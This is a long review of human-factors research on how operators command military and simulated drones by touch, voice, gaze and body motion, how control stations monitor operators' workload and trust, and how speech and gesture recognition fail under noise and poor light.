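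Eighteen participants supervised two helicopters and three drones on the way to a landing zone. They labelled the drones' photographs as neutral or hostile, responded to instrument warnings and answered radio messages. Each person used each of the three interfaces for 8.5 minutes, and the researchers varied how quickly the photographs arrived.

Participants did worst on every task when they used voice alone. They took longer to classify each photograph, classified fewer photographs, responded more slowly to warnings and answered fewer radio queries correctly. They also rated their workload higher and their situation awareness lower.

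The combined touch and voice interface did not perform significantly better than touch alone. With 18 people, the experiment could have missed a small advantage. Participants with the combined interface could also ignore the microphone and use only touch, as they would with the touch interface. Still, if voice had offered a large benefit for part of the job, they should have discovered it.

In *Effects of Touch, Voice, and Multimodal Input, and Task Load*, a journal article on the same simulated mission, Levulis, DeLucia and Kim (2018) link the poor results for voice to the commander having to speak to the control system while also talking and listening on the radio. They advise caution with voice control for people who share communication channels, even though many designers consider speaking more natural and less tiring than touching a screen.

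Participants also differed widely. Spatial ability, such as being able to imagine a scene from another position, had a correlation of 0.75 with the number of photographs a participant classified, which accounts for about 56% of the variation in that number (0.75²). If researchers gave each interface to a different small group, they could easily mistake a difference between the groups for a difference between the interfaces.

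### Splitting the work between hand and voice

Operators did better with a gamepad and speech together in Baber, Morin and colleagues (2011), *Multimodal control of sensors on multiple simulated unmanned vehicles*, a study with funding from the UK Ministry of Defence. The vehicles followed their routes by themselves, and the operator controlled their cameras. Each target was a cube with a number on it. The operator had to move and zoom the camera until the number was legible, then report whether it was odd or even. The operator also had to acknowledge occasional warnings about the state of the vehicles.

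In the first experiment, students controlled the cameras of one drone and one ground vehicle. They used a game controller, Microsoft's speech recogniser, or both, and completed three five-minute runs with each arrangement. They responded to warnings most slowly with speech alone and fastest with speech and the controller together. Their NASA-TLX workload ratings did not differ between the three arrangements.

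The students' choice of controls is more revealing than their average times. With both gamepad and speech available, 13 of the 17 students moved the camera with the gamepad and classified the targets by voice. Three used the gamepad for everything, and one used speech for everything. Baber and colleagues explain this by the type of task. Moving a camera is spatial, so a stick or button suits it, while "odd" and "even" are words, so speech suits them. An operator who speaks the answer can also keep both thumbs on the controls.

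The speech-only arrangement was also at a disadvantage because each camera command moved the view by a fixed number of pixels, so a large movement took several commands. A gamepad user could press a button repeatedly in the time it takes to say "left" twice.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of the multimodal advantage, however:

- **Order:** Half of the students began with speech and half with the gamepad, but everyone used the combination last. By then they had completed six recorded runs. Baber and colleagues found no improvement across the three runs within each arrangement, which makes practice a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.
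- **Statistics:** The published test values fit 306 separate measurements, or 18 from each of 17 people. The analysis appears to treat them all as independent, which can make a difference look more certain than it is.
- **Number of commands:** Baber and colleagues conclude that people needed fewer commands with both channels than with either one, and regard this as a sign of efficiency. But their results show the fewest commands with speech alone, which they regard as a sign that speaking was demanding. The number of commands is therefore poor evidence either way.

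A week later, the same students controlled the cameras of one, three or five ground vehicles and could choose which input to use. Fourteen of the 17 again used the gamepad for the camera and speech to classify the targets. Speech made up only about 10% of all commands because each run had just six targets to classify. Workload rose mainly when the number of vehicles went from one to three.

Spoken responses to warnings became slower with more vehicles, and the difference between one and five vehicles was significant. Gamepad responses barely changed. However, people chose how to respond to each warning, which weakens the comparison. If they spoke mainly when their thumbs were busy, the spoken responses would have come from the hardest moments.

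Baber and colleagues also report that speech led people to identify targets later, with a p-value of 0.0215. But the test statistic they give corresponds to a p-value of about 0.215, so the extra zero is probably a misprint and the effect may be due to chance.

### When the operator is also flying

Speech has a clearer advantage when the operator is steering with one hand and has to enter data with the other. Draper and others tested this in 2003 by having people fly a simulated drone manually while entering data by speech or by hand. Baber and colleagues report that speech interfered less with the flying. In *Commercial Speech Recognition Technology in the Military Domain*, Williamson, Draper and Calhoun (2005) describe research on speech and manual input in a drone control station simulator and conclude that speech offers clear military benefits when designers apply it properly.

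An operator can say a radio frequency without taking a hand off the stick to type it. Most of this benefit disappears if an autopilot flies the drone and the operator's hands are free.

Fighter pilots who direct drones must also fly their own aircraft. In *Comparison of Delegation Methods* (Dudek and Schulte, 2023), ten participants assigned tasks to drones from a simulated fighter jet. They could use a touchscreen, speak, or look at an item and press a button on the throttle or stick. Touch was fastest on average, followed by voice. The number of errors differed only slightly between methods.

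When participants could choose, however, they mostly used voice, followed by eye tracking. Both methods were slower, but participants probably preferred them because they could keep their hands on the flight controls. The average time for an order does not show how much giving it interrupts other tasks. A pilot in a turn may do better to spend an extra second speaking than to take one hand off the controls for a moment.

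Participants also used the modalities as backups for each other. They tried eye tracking, then switched to another modality when it did not work as they wanted. An experiment that tests each modality separately can't show this benefit.

### What operators chose at a desk

The US Air Force Research Laboratory gave operators a similar choice at a desk and got a very different result. Its IMPACT control station lets one person supervise drones, ground vehicles and boats defending a simulated military base. The operator calls a "play", such as air surveillance of a particular building, and the software chooses a vehicle and plans its route. Operators could complete every step with a mouse, a touchscreen or speech.

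The laboratory published two experiments in 2017, with results from 14 people who knew unmanned vehicles or base defence.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Operators in the results | 6 | 8 |
| Vehicles | 6 | 12 |
| Available plays | 13 | 25 |
| Missions with IMPACT | One of 20 minutes | Two of 60 minutes each |
| Use of speech for plays | Two operators | 3 of 388 plays |
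| Use of touch for plays | One operator | None |

In the first experiment, the two people who spoke their orders still confirmed them with a mouse click. The one person who used touch never completed a play correctly. The laboratory then made the touch targets larger, expanded the speech vocabulary from 84 to 322 words, and gave the next group a full day of training. That group used speech and touch even less, calling 385 of 388 plays with the mouse.

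Unreliable technology explains part of this. The speech system got 22% of words wrong in the first experiment and 23% in the second, even when operators kept to the permitted phrases. If errors were independent, it would recognise every word of a three-word command only about 48% of the time. The touchscreen sometimes needed several taps. Its icons were 6 mm across at first and 8 mm later, while a US military design standard recommends about 15 mm.

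The mouse also suited the task well. An operator could right-click on a building and choose from a short menu of the plays available there. To use touch, they had to reach across a large monitor and cover part of the map with their hand. For plays that the first group completed correctly, the average times for mouse and speech differed by only 2.5 seconds, so speech did not save enough time to make up for its errors.

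In the second experiment, two operators called plays by voice but did not confirm them straight away, leaving them open while they worked on others. These plays took 14 minutes on average to complete. Better speech recognition would not fix this problem. Operators can give a spoken order while their hands and eyes are busy elsewhere, so they may more easily forget that they still need to confirm it.

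Yet the same group willingly used speech to ask questions. When a commander wanted to know how soon a vehicle could reach a gate, operators usually asked the software aloud, even though it recognized speech poorly. The interface had no icon for such a question, so without speech they would have had to look up several vehicles and compare them.

The researchers also cite an earlier flight demonstration in which operators reacted faster to mission events when using speech because they could skip several menu steps. Speech therefore seems most useful when one sentence replaces a search or a long series of clicks, and IMPACT's menus had already removed most of those clicks.

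### Pointing on a map

To assign a task on a map, an operator must specify a place as well as an action, and places are often tedious to describe aloud. Taylor, Purman and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-modal interaction for UAS control*, first studied how operators might give tasks to a drone without menus. They then built a prototype in which the operator draws on a map while speaking, for example sketching a route and saying "follow this route". If something is missing or the system misunderstands, it asks a question.

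In the early study, pointing and basic sketches of points, routes and areas made up about 85% of what people drew. This suggests that designers need to support only a few shapes, which makes recognition much easier.

Taylor and colleagues worked with drone operators to compare the prototype with a menu interface on usability, time on task and mission effectiveness. The prototype also used dialogue, including prompts for missing details, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sketching and speech.

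The same difficulty affects *IGUANA* (2025), a study of mixed-reality headsets for flying consumer drones. Its results suggest that people were more accurate and had a lower workload with a three-dimensional map than with a two-stick controller. But people using the sticks had to fly the drone themselves, instead of just choosing on the map where it should go. Steering directly by moving a virtual ball took practice, partly because people could not feel the ball in their hand.

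Pointing without a physical device has other drawbacks. In *The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing* (2026), 69 participants wearing headsets selected targets by gaze and by hand. They made errors in 19.1% of selections by gaze and 1.8% by hand. Gaze was also slightly slower, at 1.19 seconds per movement compared with 1.09. None of the targets was a drone, but an operator selecting one of several icons on a map faces much the same task.

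*Comparative Evaluation of an XR Pen-based Control Interface* (2026) compares four interfaces for sending a ground robot to a destination. Workload was about 40 out of 100 with hand gestures, compared with 26 with a conventional screen. Average completion times ranged from 56 to 64 seconds across the four interfaces and did not differ significantly.

### Steering several things at once

The clearest recent gain was in continuous steering. In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View*, 14 people flew a simulated swarm through gates with body movements and with an ordinary drone transmitter, and seven started with each interface. Both interfaces controlled the same swarm software, and participants saw the same picture through a headset, so the comparison doesn't confuse the effect of the input method with the effect of automation, as many others do.

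Body movement cut the average completion time by 22.4 seconds, or 19.4%, and 13 of the 14 participants were faster. The swarm's path was 7% shorter. Body movement did not detectably change how close the swarm passed to the centre of each gate, how many drones crashed, or how many lost contact with the rest.

The command records show that people saved time by changing several commands at once. With body movement, they did this for 52% of the time they were actively steering, compared with 30% with the transmitter. They adjusted forward speed and the spacing between drones together 10.5% of the time with body movement and 0.3% with the transmitter, whose separate spacing knob made this harder.

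The result therefore partly reflects the transmitter's design, and a better arrangement of buttons might allow some of the same coordination. The researchers also calibrated the body interface to each person and smoothed its commands, while everyone used the same transmitter settings. The transmitter's height control did not spring back to the centre, which may help explain why the swarm made 44% less unnecessary vertical movement with body control.

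All 14 participants found body movement more physically demanding than the transmitter, by an average of 40.7 points on a 100-point scale. Eight preferred body movement, five preferred the transmitter, and one had no preference. The participants were young adults who sat in a chair for about an hour. A pilot strapped into a cockpit can't lean sideways to steer a swarm, and a soldier could not keep making these movements for a whole patrol.

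### Messages from the drone to the operator

Researchers also call an interface multimodal when it presents information through several senses. Evidence for multimodal alerts of this kind doesn't show that multimodal commands are better.

Maza and others studied combinations of visual, audible and tactile alerts at a drone control station with one operator and three screens. Sound can help in this setup because an operator looking at the left screen can still hear an alert from the right one. Baber and colleagues cite this study among the work suggesting that multimodal displays reduce workload, but add that sounds help only if they don't interfere with other audible warnings.

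*Multimodal feedback enhances human belief updating performance and reduces cognitive load* found that people supervising drones in a city noticed changing conditions faster and more accurately with visual and tactile feedback together than with either alone. The tactile signal drew their attention, and the display showed what had changed.

A better visual display can help operators even without engaging another sense. *A study on design and multimodal evaluation of intuitive interfaces* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a conventional display with an "intuitive" one for teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The new display highlighted changes in targets' state, used flicker and colour to show drones' planned actions, and replaced some text with icons. In a simulated battle, its users had better situation awareness and lower workload ratings (p = 0.003).

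"Multimodal" in that title refers to Qu and colleagues' use of behaviour, eye movements and brain signals to evaluate the display. Their experiment suggests that a designer with a limited budget might help operators more by improving the display than by adding voice control. But different people used the two displays, so some of the difference may have come from the groups.

### Are more modalities better?

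The strongest claim for multimodal interfaces is that combining channels works better than using the best single channel. The helicopter experiment found no significant advantage for the combined interface. The gamepad experiment did find one, but only in responses to warnings, and the combined interface was always tested last. IMPACT's operators had three channels but used one almost exclusively.

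Extra channels have two plausible benefits. They let people divide a job into parts, as most of the students did with the camera and the targets, and they provide a backup, as in the fighter simulator. Neither benefit requires the software to fuse the signals.

An extra channel also has drawbacks. Operators have to learn its commands and decide when to use it, and its feedback takes up screen space. They may also be reluctant to switch to it. One IMPACT operator commented that after using the mouse, it made no sense to change to something else.

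Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing optimal interaction for a cooperative operation interface of manned/unmanned aerial vehicle*, tested a multimodal cockpit display that assigns three tasks to touch gestures, three to voice and three to a combination, and compared all nine with single taps. The comparison shows whether the method chosen for each task is better than tapping, but not whether voice is better than gestures, because people never did the same task with both. Any difference between the two could come from the tasks themselves, since opening a radar warning panel may be easier than moving a window.

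### What better speech recognition could change

Most of these experiments used speech recognisers that are far behind current ones. The recogniser in the gamepad study dates from 2011 or earlier, and the one in IMPACT got more than one word in five wrong. Better technology could overturn some of the findings but would barely change others.

| Finding | Likely effect of better recognition | What would remain |
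|---|---|---|
| IMPACT operators avoided speech | They would probably use it more, because they would repeat fewer commands | The mouse was already quick, and people forgot to confirm spoken orders |
| Voice did worst in the helicopter | Fewer repeats and corrections | The operator still can't talk to a drone and a colleague at the same time |
| Moving a camera by voice was awkward | Little, if the command is still "left" | Describing small movements takes longer than making them |
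| Speech interfered less with manual flying | A larger advantage | Speaking and listening still take attention |

The limits on attention are the hardest to remove. People can press a button while listening to the radio, but they struggle to compose an order while following someone else's message. Even with perfect speech recognition, the helicopter commander could not give a voice command and talk to someone else at the same time.

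Language models could also help with the camera. An operator might say "show me the red truck" instead of steering, and the software would find it. This would turn a spatial task into a verbal one, but it would also add automation, so a fair comparison would give the gamepad user the same software and let them click on the truck.

Recent work on language models has not yet provided that comparison. *Chat with UAV* (2025) includes a user study comparing a language-model interface with a traditional ground station, but participants watched video clips of the resulting flights. Their answers show which flight they preferred, not how long it took to give the order or how hard it would be to correct a mistake. The system's online language model also adds delays that direct manual control doesn't have. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) cites another language-model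 interface, which controls a whole team of drones, but its developers did no human study.

Even when the system recognizes a spoken order correctly, the swarm may not respond the same way each time. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) points out that a language model can produce different control outputs from identical inputs. Operators can stop closely checking a button once they learn that it always does the same thing, but they have to keep checking spoken orders if the results vary, and that could use up the time they saved by speaking.

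The most useful next experiment would repeat the helicopter mission with a current speech recogniser, trained crews and realistic radio traffic. It would compare touch alone with touch plus voice, and record whether people use touch or voice for each order. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here does this.

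## What is gained when the system monitors the operator?

An interface that monitors its operator can offer help when they need it, or change the display before they fall behind. Several experiments report gains, but few show that the gains came from the monitoring rather than from the help provided with it.

Implicit sensing uses the operator's eyes, heart or posture to estimate how busy, attentive or trusting they are. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), divides the process into monitoring, estimation and adaptation. Sensors record signals such as pupil diameter, and a model uses them to estimate, for example, workload. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the software might highlight an urgent drone, simplify the display, sound an alert or take over a task.

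Every one of these signals can also change for reasons unrelated to the operator's state of mind.

| Signal | What software infers from it | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and duration of gaze | Attention, sometimes trust | Flashing icons, habit, tracker error |
| Pupil diameter | Workload, which tends to widen the pupil | Brightness of the screen and the room |
| Blinking | Workload or fatigue | Dry air, bright light |
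| Heart rate and its variability | Workload or stress | Physical effort, talking, fitness |
| Posture | Alertness or fatigue | An uncomfortable seat, a moving vehicle |

Pupil size changes with light as well as workload. If an operator in a dark room opens a bright menu to deal with an emergency, their pupils shrink, and the software could record a fall in workload just as it rises. Blinks also hide the pupil from the tracker. *Uncovering and Addressing Blink-Related Challenges in Using Eye Tracking for Interactive Systems* (Grootjen, Weingärtner and Mayer, 2024) proposes a standard way to clean up the data, because the choice of processing method can introduce errors.

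### A station that suggests the next drone

*Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019) compared a conventional control station with an adaptive one. Thirty volunteers, with an average age of 23, used both stations to supervise six simulated drones. South Korea's defence research agency provided most of the funding.

The drones followed their routes by themselves. Whenever one entered a mission zone, the volunteer had to search a photograph for a target before the drone left the zone. If they found one, they clicked "Detect" on a reconnaissance task or "Fire" on a strike task. If they found none, they clicked "Missed" or "Abort". Each session had 170 tasks in about 10 minutes, or one every 3.5 seconds.

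The adaptive station displayed which drone to deal with next. Its rule depended on how long each drone had left and how long the operator usually needed for a task, which the researchers measured during practice. For example, if an operator needs 3 seconds and two drones have 2 and 4 seconds left, the operator can't finish the first in time and should go to the second. If the drones have 4 and 7 seconds left, the operator should start with the more urgent one, which leaves 4 seconds for the other. The rule also used the operator's gaze, presumably to allow for the drone they were already dealing with.

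| Average result | Conventional station | Adaptive station |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Tasks successful | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Time per task | 3.20 seconds | 2.93 seconds |
| Fan-out | 3.01 | 3.26 |
| Pupil diameter | 4.32 mm | 4.18 mm |
| Share of time spent blinking | 7.6% | 6.8% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in blinking. (The paper's text gives a p-value of 0.064 for the success rate, but that figure belongs to the blink result. The correct value appears to be 0.002.)

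With the adaptive station, volunteers completed about three more tasks out of 170, and the number of successful tasks also rose by about three. The share they completed unsuccessfully stayed at about 7%, or 12 tasks per session. The station therefore seems to have helped people reach tasks in time without making them better at judging the photographs, which is the more important ability for a strike task.

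Lim and colleagues calculated fan-out by dividing the time available for tasks by the time people needed. It rises when people work faster, so the higher fan-out is not separate evidence of a benefit. They thought the difficulty needed adjusting because scores were already around 90%. A harder test might show a larger benefit.

#### Was it the eye tracker?

Only one of the adaptive station's four new features, the suggested next drone, depended on gaze. The other three were a time bar that turned red when a drone had 5 seconds or less left, a control panel that changed colour in the same way, and a display of the remaining time on that panel. On a scale where 0 meant irrelevant and 1 meant a little helpful, the volunteers rated the panel colour highest, at 1.27 on average, and the suggested drone at 0.40.

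The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from gaze sensing, and the colours alone might explain most of it. A better comparison would give both stations the colours and remaining times, and suggestions to only one. A third version could base its suggestions on time alone, which would show whether the eye tracker adds anything.

The order of the sessions is also unclear. The paper's description of the procedure puts the conventional station first and the adaptive one second, while its results section describes the order as random. Because everyone used both stations, differences between people can't explain the improvement. But if everyone used the adaptive station second, some of the improvement could have come from the extra ten minutes of practice.

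Lim and colleagues interpret the smaller pupils as a sign of lower workload. However, the two stations had different screen colours, so light could have caused some of the 3% difference. The other eye measurements were also inconclusive. The researchers expected slower eye movements with the adaptive station but found faster ones, which they attribute to volunteers checking the new features. Volunteers also blinked slightly less, which the team's earlier work had linked to higher workload. They rated how helpful the features were but not their own workload, which would have been a useful check.

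### When the station misjudges the operator

The suggestion rule could also give bad advice, because it relied on an average task time from practice. Suppose an operator who normally needs 3 seconds per task gets tired and now needs 4.5. With 4 seconds left on one drone and 7 on another, the rule would still send them to the first. They would run out of time there and have only 3 seconds left for the second, so they would miss both. If they had started with the second drone, they would have completed one task. A station meant to help overloaded operators should keep updating its estimate of their speed.

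Adaptation can also change the signals it depends on. A new warning attracts the operator's eyes, and the software may register a change in attention that it caused. If the station takes over a task, the operator's workload falls, and the station may hand the task back too soon. Designers can reduce this switching by setting a lower workload threshold for returning a task than for taking it over, but then the operator has less to do for longer.

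Vogl and colleagues think it is not yet technically feasible to turn raw, noisy body signals into useful action, so they estimated workload from the tasks people were doing. Their software had a workload score for each of 192 combinations of tasks, and it chose which task to automate when the total became too high. This let them study how automation should intervene without first building a reliable workload sensor.

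Twenty-four US Army aviators tried four versions of the software in a simplified cockpit simulation. Each version either took over a task by itself or suggested that the aviator hand it over, and either explained what it was doing and why or gave less information.

Aviators understood the situation better and relied on the automation more appropriately when they could decide whether to hand over a task. Explanations increased their workload and changed how they scanned the screen, but comprehension was better without explanations. Vogl and colleagues therefore recommend that the system ask before taking over and give explanations selectively or on request.

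That result also shows why gaze is poor evidence of understanding. An operator can look at a warning while thinking about something else, or read it and misunderstand it. This would matter a great deal if someone used a gaze log to show that an operator had reviewed a target.

A drone station that follows this advice would suggest the next drone, as the Korean one did, and leave the operator to select it. A wrong suggestion would distract the operator only briefly, but an unwanted switch could interrupt a strike decision. However, an overwhelmed operator may be too busy to answer a prompt, and an incapacitated one can't. Some automatic takeovers, such as those that avoid a collision, are probably still worth having.

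Much larger gains may be possible. Russell's 2005 dissertation, *Operator State Estimation for Adaptive Aiding in Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles*, reports that help triggered by the operator's state increased mission effectiveness by 67%. To attribute such a gain to the sensing, researchers would also have to test the same amount of help given at times unrelated to the operator's state. Without that comparison, they couldn't rule out that the help would have worked just as well without sensors.

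### Can software tell whether a pilot trusts it?

Operators who trust automation too much may miss its mistakes, and those who trust it too little waste time checking it. Tracking their gaze seems a promising way to tell the two groups apart, because a pilot who keeps looking back at the automation may not trust it.

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which worked on AI pilots for dogfights, tried to measure this trust. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, a trade press report, describes how a team led by SoarTech modelled trust from pilots' physiological data and their interactions with the system. The next step was to compare that trust with what the AI could do. Collins Aerospace and the University of Iowa supported the work.

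Researchers from those two organisations also ran an experiment in real aircraft. In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022), nine pilots managed a mission while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers derived possible indicators of trust from how often pilots disengaged the agent, how much they visually checked it, and their mental workload. They validated these indicators against the pilots' own assessments.

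Highland and colleagues left it to future work to determine whether a measured level of trust was appropriate, too high or too low. Eye tracking alone cannot show this, because the right level of trust depends on how reliable the agent is in the given situation. Pilots also routinely check instruments they trust, so checking does not necessarily indicate distrust.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes a later experiment, partly funded through ACE, with an attention-calibration system designed to direct pilots' attention as well as measure it. The system was tested during live combat manoeuvres, with software agents simulated as controlling the aircraft. Pilots using it did better on their other tasks, trusted the agents more and had a lower workload. The better performance is encouraging, but the increase in trust is desirable only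 if the agents are reliable enough to justify it.

#### A model that nearly always gives the same answer

Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024) tried to predict trust from gaze alone in *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*. They used data from an experiment by Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), reported in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*. Participants used four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Software recommended flight paths, and the quality of its recommendations changed every three minutes without warning. Participants regularly rated their trust from 1 to 5.

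Gibbs and colleagues mapped where each of 22 participants looked during the 30 seconds before each trust rating. They then trained models to classify the rating as low or high for that person. The best model was right 76% of the time. It detected all of the low-trust cases, and 76% of the cases it labelled low trust were correct.

Gibbs and colleagues regard this as reliable, but the three figures together imply that about 76% of all cases were low trust and that the model labelled almost every case as low trust. A program that ignored the eye tracker and always output "low trust" would score the same. Adding a pupil-based measure of mental effort did not improve the best model. A model meant to work for new people also performed poorly, so each operator would have to supply their own training data.

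Gaze was more scattered when trust ratings were low. This may reflect trust, but it may also reflect the task, because a bad recommendation could send a drone through a no-fly zone and give the operator more of the map to inspect.

#### Heart rate, or just asking

Scielzo and Lin (2025) describe the gaze model as accurate in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, then test a different signal. Their 28 participants, half of them pilots, used an F-16 simulator to direct four drones against air defences. A tablet displayed a score for the software's confidence that each radar contact was a real target, and the experimenters sometimes made these scores misleading.

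Participants wore a wrist sensor, but the simulator's metal shell disrupted its wireless connection, and because of procedural mistakes, only the pilots' heart data were available. Their heart rates changed around messages telling them whether they had identified a target correctly. The difference was statistically significant but small, at about 0.07 standard deviations. Surprise or relief at the message could also explain it.

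Asking people worked much better. On the five-point scale, participants rated their trust at an average of 3.82 in missions with mostly good recommendations and 2.37 in missions with mostly bad ones. They entered the rating on the tablet, which prompted them after 45 seconds. Answering takes some attention, and people may not answer honestly, but this method doesn't need software to interpret changes in pulse.

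Scielzo and Lin also found that trust depended heavily on the software's accuracy at the start of a mission and changed little if the accuracy changed later. A station could warn an operator who still trusts software that has become unreliable, but only if it could detect the drop in reliability, and it could then show the warning to every operator, regardless of their gaze or heart rate.

### Letting a teammate see the gaze

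Gaze sharing uses an eye tracker to show one operator where another is looking. A teammate who knows the task interprets the gaze, so the software doesn't have to infer workload or trust.

In *Gaze Sharing, a Double-Edged Sword*, 35 pairs supervised simulated drones under three conditions: no gaze sharing, a dot showing where their partner was looking, and a trail showing where their partner had just looked. The trail improved performance and team situation awareness and reduced workload. The dot made performance and awareness worse than they were without gaze sharing.

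Participants preferred the trail because it was easy to see and let them follow their partner's recent gaze. With a dot, an operator who briefly looks away misses where their partner looked in the meantime. But in a study of industrial monitoring in *Ergonomics*, Yuan, Zhang and Sun found that the dot reliably improved situation awareness, while the trail mainly reduced workload. Designers therefore need to test the display with the task it is meant for.

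Shared gaze seems to work best alongside speech. In a 2025 experiment at the University of Virginia, 24 pairs of students handled up to 16 simulated drones. They scored 8% higher when they could talk and see each other's gaze trails than when they could only talk, and they found the work less mentally demanding. When they could see the trails but not talk, they did not score significantly higher than when they could only talk. An operator can see that a partner is looking at a drone, but may still need to ask whether the partner intends to deal with it.

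### The operator's privacy

A station that monitors its operator keeps a record of that person as well as the mission. The record might show that the operator was tired, lost concentration or distrusted an order from the software. Lim and colleagues describe a General Atomics ground station that can classify an operator's ability to work and store the result. Commanders could use such data to schedule rest, but also in promotion decisions or investigations.

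Unlike volunteers in an experiment, who can withdraw, soldiers can't easily refuse to use the equipment they are assigned. Operators who fear the consequences may try to look attentive, for example by glancing at every warning, which would make the gaze data less useful for safety. Models like the one Gibbs and colleagues tested would need examples from each operator, so the military might have to store biometric data linked to individuals.

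Armed forces could limit the risk by processing the signals inside the station, deleting the raw recordings after use and keeping them out of personnel files. Deletion would conflict with accident investigations, so operators should know in advance which data the station keeps and who can see them. For some purposes, designers can avoid the problem by using a workload model like the one Vogl and colleagues used, which works from the list of current tasks and needs no data from the operator's body.

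## How often do these interfaces fail, and how are misread commands stopped?

Measured failure rates range from under 1% to 100%, depending on the command and the conditions. In one laboratory test, a speech recogniser identified "go forward" from every speaker in a quiet room but from none once the noise reached 80 decibels. Designers therefore put checks between the recogniser and the drone, each of which stops only some errors.

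### Three kinds of error

In a false activation, the system acts on a command the operator didn't give. In a missed command, it fails to act on one the operator gave. In a substituted command, it carries out a different command from the one given, such as flying left instead of right. How much each error matters depends on the command.

| Order | False activation | Missed command | Substituted command |
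|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: "go right" | The drone moves unexpectedly | The drone stays put and the operator repeats the order | The drone flies the wrong way, perhaps into something |
| Sensor: "look at the north gate" | The camera leaves what the operator was watching | The operator loses a few seconds | The operator may study the wrong gate without noticing |
| Weapon: "engage target two" | An attack that nobody ordered | A lost opportunity, or troops left without support | An attack on the wrong target |

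For most navigation orders, substitution is the worst of the three errors, because the operator expects movement and may not immediately notice that the drone is going the wrong way. "Stop" is an exception, because missing it can cause a crash. Errors in sensor orders are usually easy to reverse, but an unnoticed substitution can lead to a much more serious mistake if a later weapon order refers to whatever the camera is showing. For weapon orders, false activation and substitution matter most because nobody can undo them, although missing an order to hold fire may be as bad as firing without an order.

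Ameri and colleagues found that their voice system had trouble distinguishing "abort" from "suspend". Both words mean stopping in everyday speech, but "suspend" makes the drone hover, while "abort" ends the mission and makes the drone return or land. If an operator says "halt" and the system interprets it as "abort", the drone could land in enemy territory.

Missed and substituted commands can be reported as a share of the commands given. False activations should also be reported per hour, because they can happen while the operator is silent. A keyword recogniser that checks the sound every 100 milliseconds makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If one decision in 100,000 is a false activation, the system registers a command the operator never gave about once every three hours.

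### Noise and speech

For the doctoral thesis *Multimodal Speech and Visual Gesture Control Interface Technique* (2019), Abioye measured how noise affects spoken drone commands. Thirty-seven people each spoke 12 commands at seven noise levels, from 55 to 85 decibels. These were the results for "go forward":

| Noise (decibels) | Usable recordings | Both words recognised | One word | Neither word |
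|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 35 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| 65 | 36 | 27 | 5 | 4 |
| 70 | 36 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| 75 | 36 | 8 | 7 | 21 |
| 80 | 36 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| 85 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

The software recognised other commands much more reliably. In 75 decibels of noise, it recognised "stop" 91% of the time and "land" over 90%. At 80 decibels, the figures were 64% and about 67%. It recognised "hover" least reliably, at only 22% in 65 decibels. At least with this recogniser, "stop" is therefore a better spoken command than "hover" for halting a drone in mid-air.

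Across all 12 commands, average recognition was about 65% at 75 decibels and under 5% at 85. These averages give partial credit for each correct word, so they overstate how many complete commands were recognized. For "go forward" at 75 decibels, the software got 32% of the words right but only 22% of the complete commands. The scoring also doesn't distinguish missed commands from substituted ones. If the software transcribed "go forward" as "go backward", it would still score one correct word out of two.

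Abioye recommends a practical noise limit of 75 decibels for this kind of speech control, and notes that most small multirotor drones are louder than that. The recogniser was an offline system based on hidden Markov models, and current ones should do better. But noise also made the newer system of Ameri and colleagues less accurate, more so for some commands than others. It recognised "altitude" almost perfectly even with noise, but did far worse on "zoom" than on any other command, partly because "zoom" sounds like "soon" and "zone".

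A better microphone may help more than better speech recognition software. *Human-Robot Interface*, a US Army review (Chen, Haas and colleagues, 2006), covered throat and bone-conduction microphones, which pick up the voice through the body instead of the air. The company Think-A-Move put the microphone inside the ear canal, behind an earpiece that blocks up to 30 decibels of outside noise. If it blocked the full 30, noise of 105 decibels would reach the microphone at about 75.

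That system, called SPEAR, went through field trials with the US military. Czerniak, Juneja and colleagues (2009), in *Field experiments using SPEAR*, describe an experiment at Fort Benning on using speech alongside a hand controller. Pruthi and Liu report on an Army experiment at the same base and a Marine Corps assessment at Camp Pendleton. All of these trials used ground robots, which can usually wait for the operator to repeat a missed command. A fixed-wing drone keeps flying while the operator repeats it.

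### Light and gestures

Abioye also tested how well a camera recognised five finger gestures in light from 10 to 1,400 lux, roughly from twilight to an overcast day. The thesis rates recognition from 1 (complete failure) to 10 (perfectly steady). A score of 5 means the software recognised all the gestures but the result flickered rapidly.

Brighter light seems to have helped noticeably in some conditions, although results were often mediocre even in brighter light. The thesis concludes that lighting and background had almost no effect, less than 0.5%, but that percentage is misleading because it is the slope of the fitted line for each additional lux. Over 1,000 lux, the slopes add up to between 0.4 and 3.4 points on the ten-point scale, depending on the colour of the light and the background. With mixed light and a blue background, for example, the line rises from about 4 to almost 6.

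The experiment tested only light levels far below direct sunlight, which can reach 100,000 lux, and did not test darkness. A soldier may have to work in both bright sun and darkness on the same day.

### Vibration, gloves, stress and acceleration

Noise and light mostly affect one sensor each, but other conditions of military work can affect several at once. A shaking vehicle moves the operator's hand, disturbs the voice and shifts the eye tracker. In a hard turn at six times normal gravity, a pilot's arm weighs six times as much, and the straining and breathing needed to stay conscious interrupt speech.

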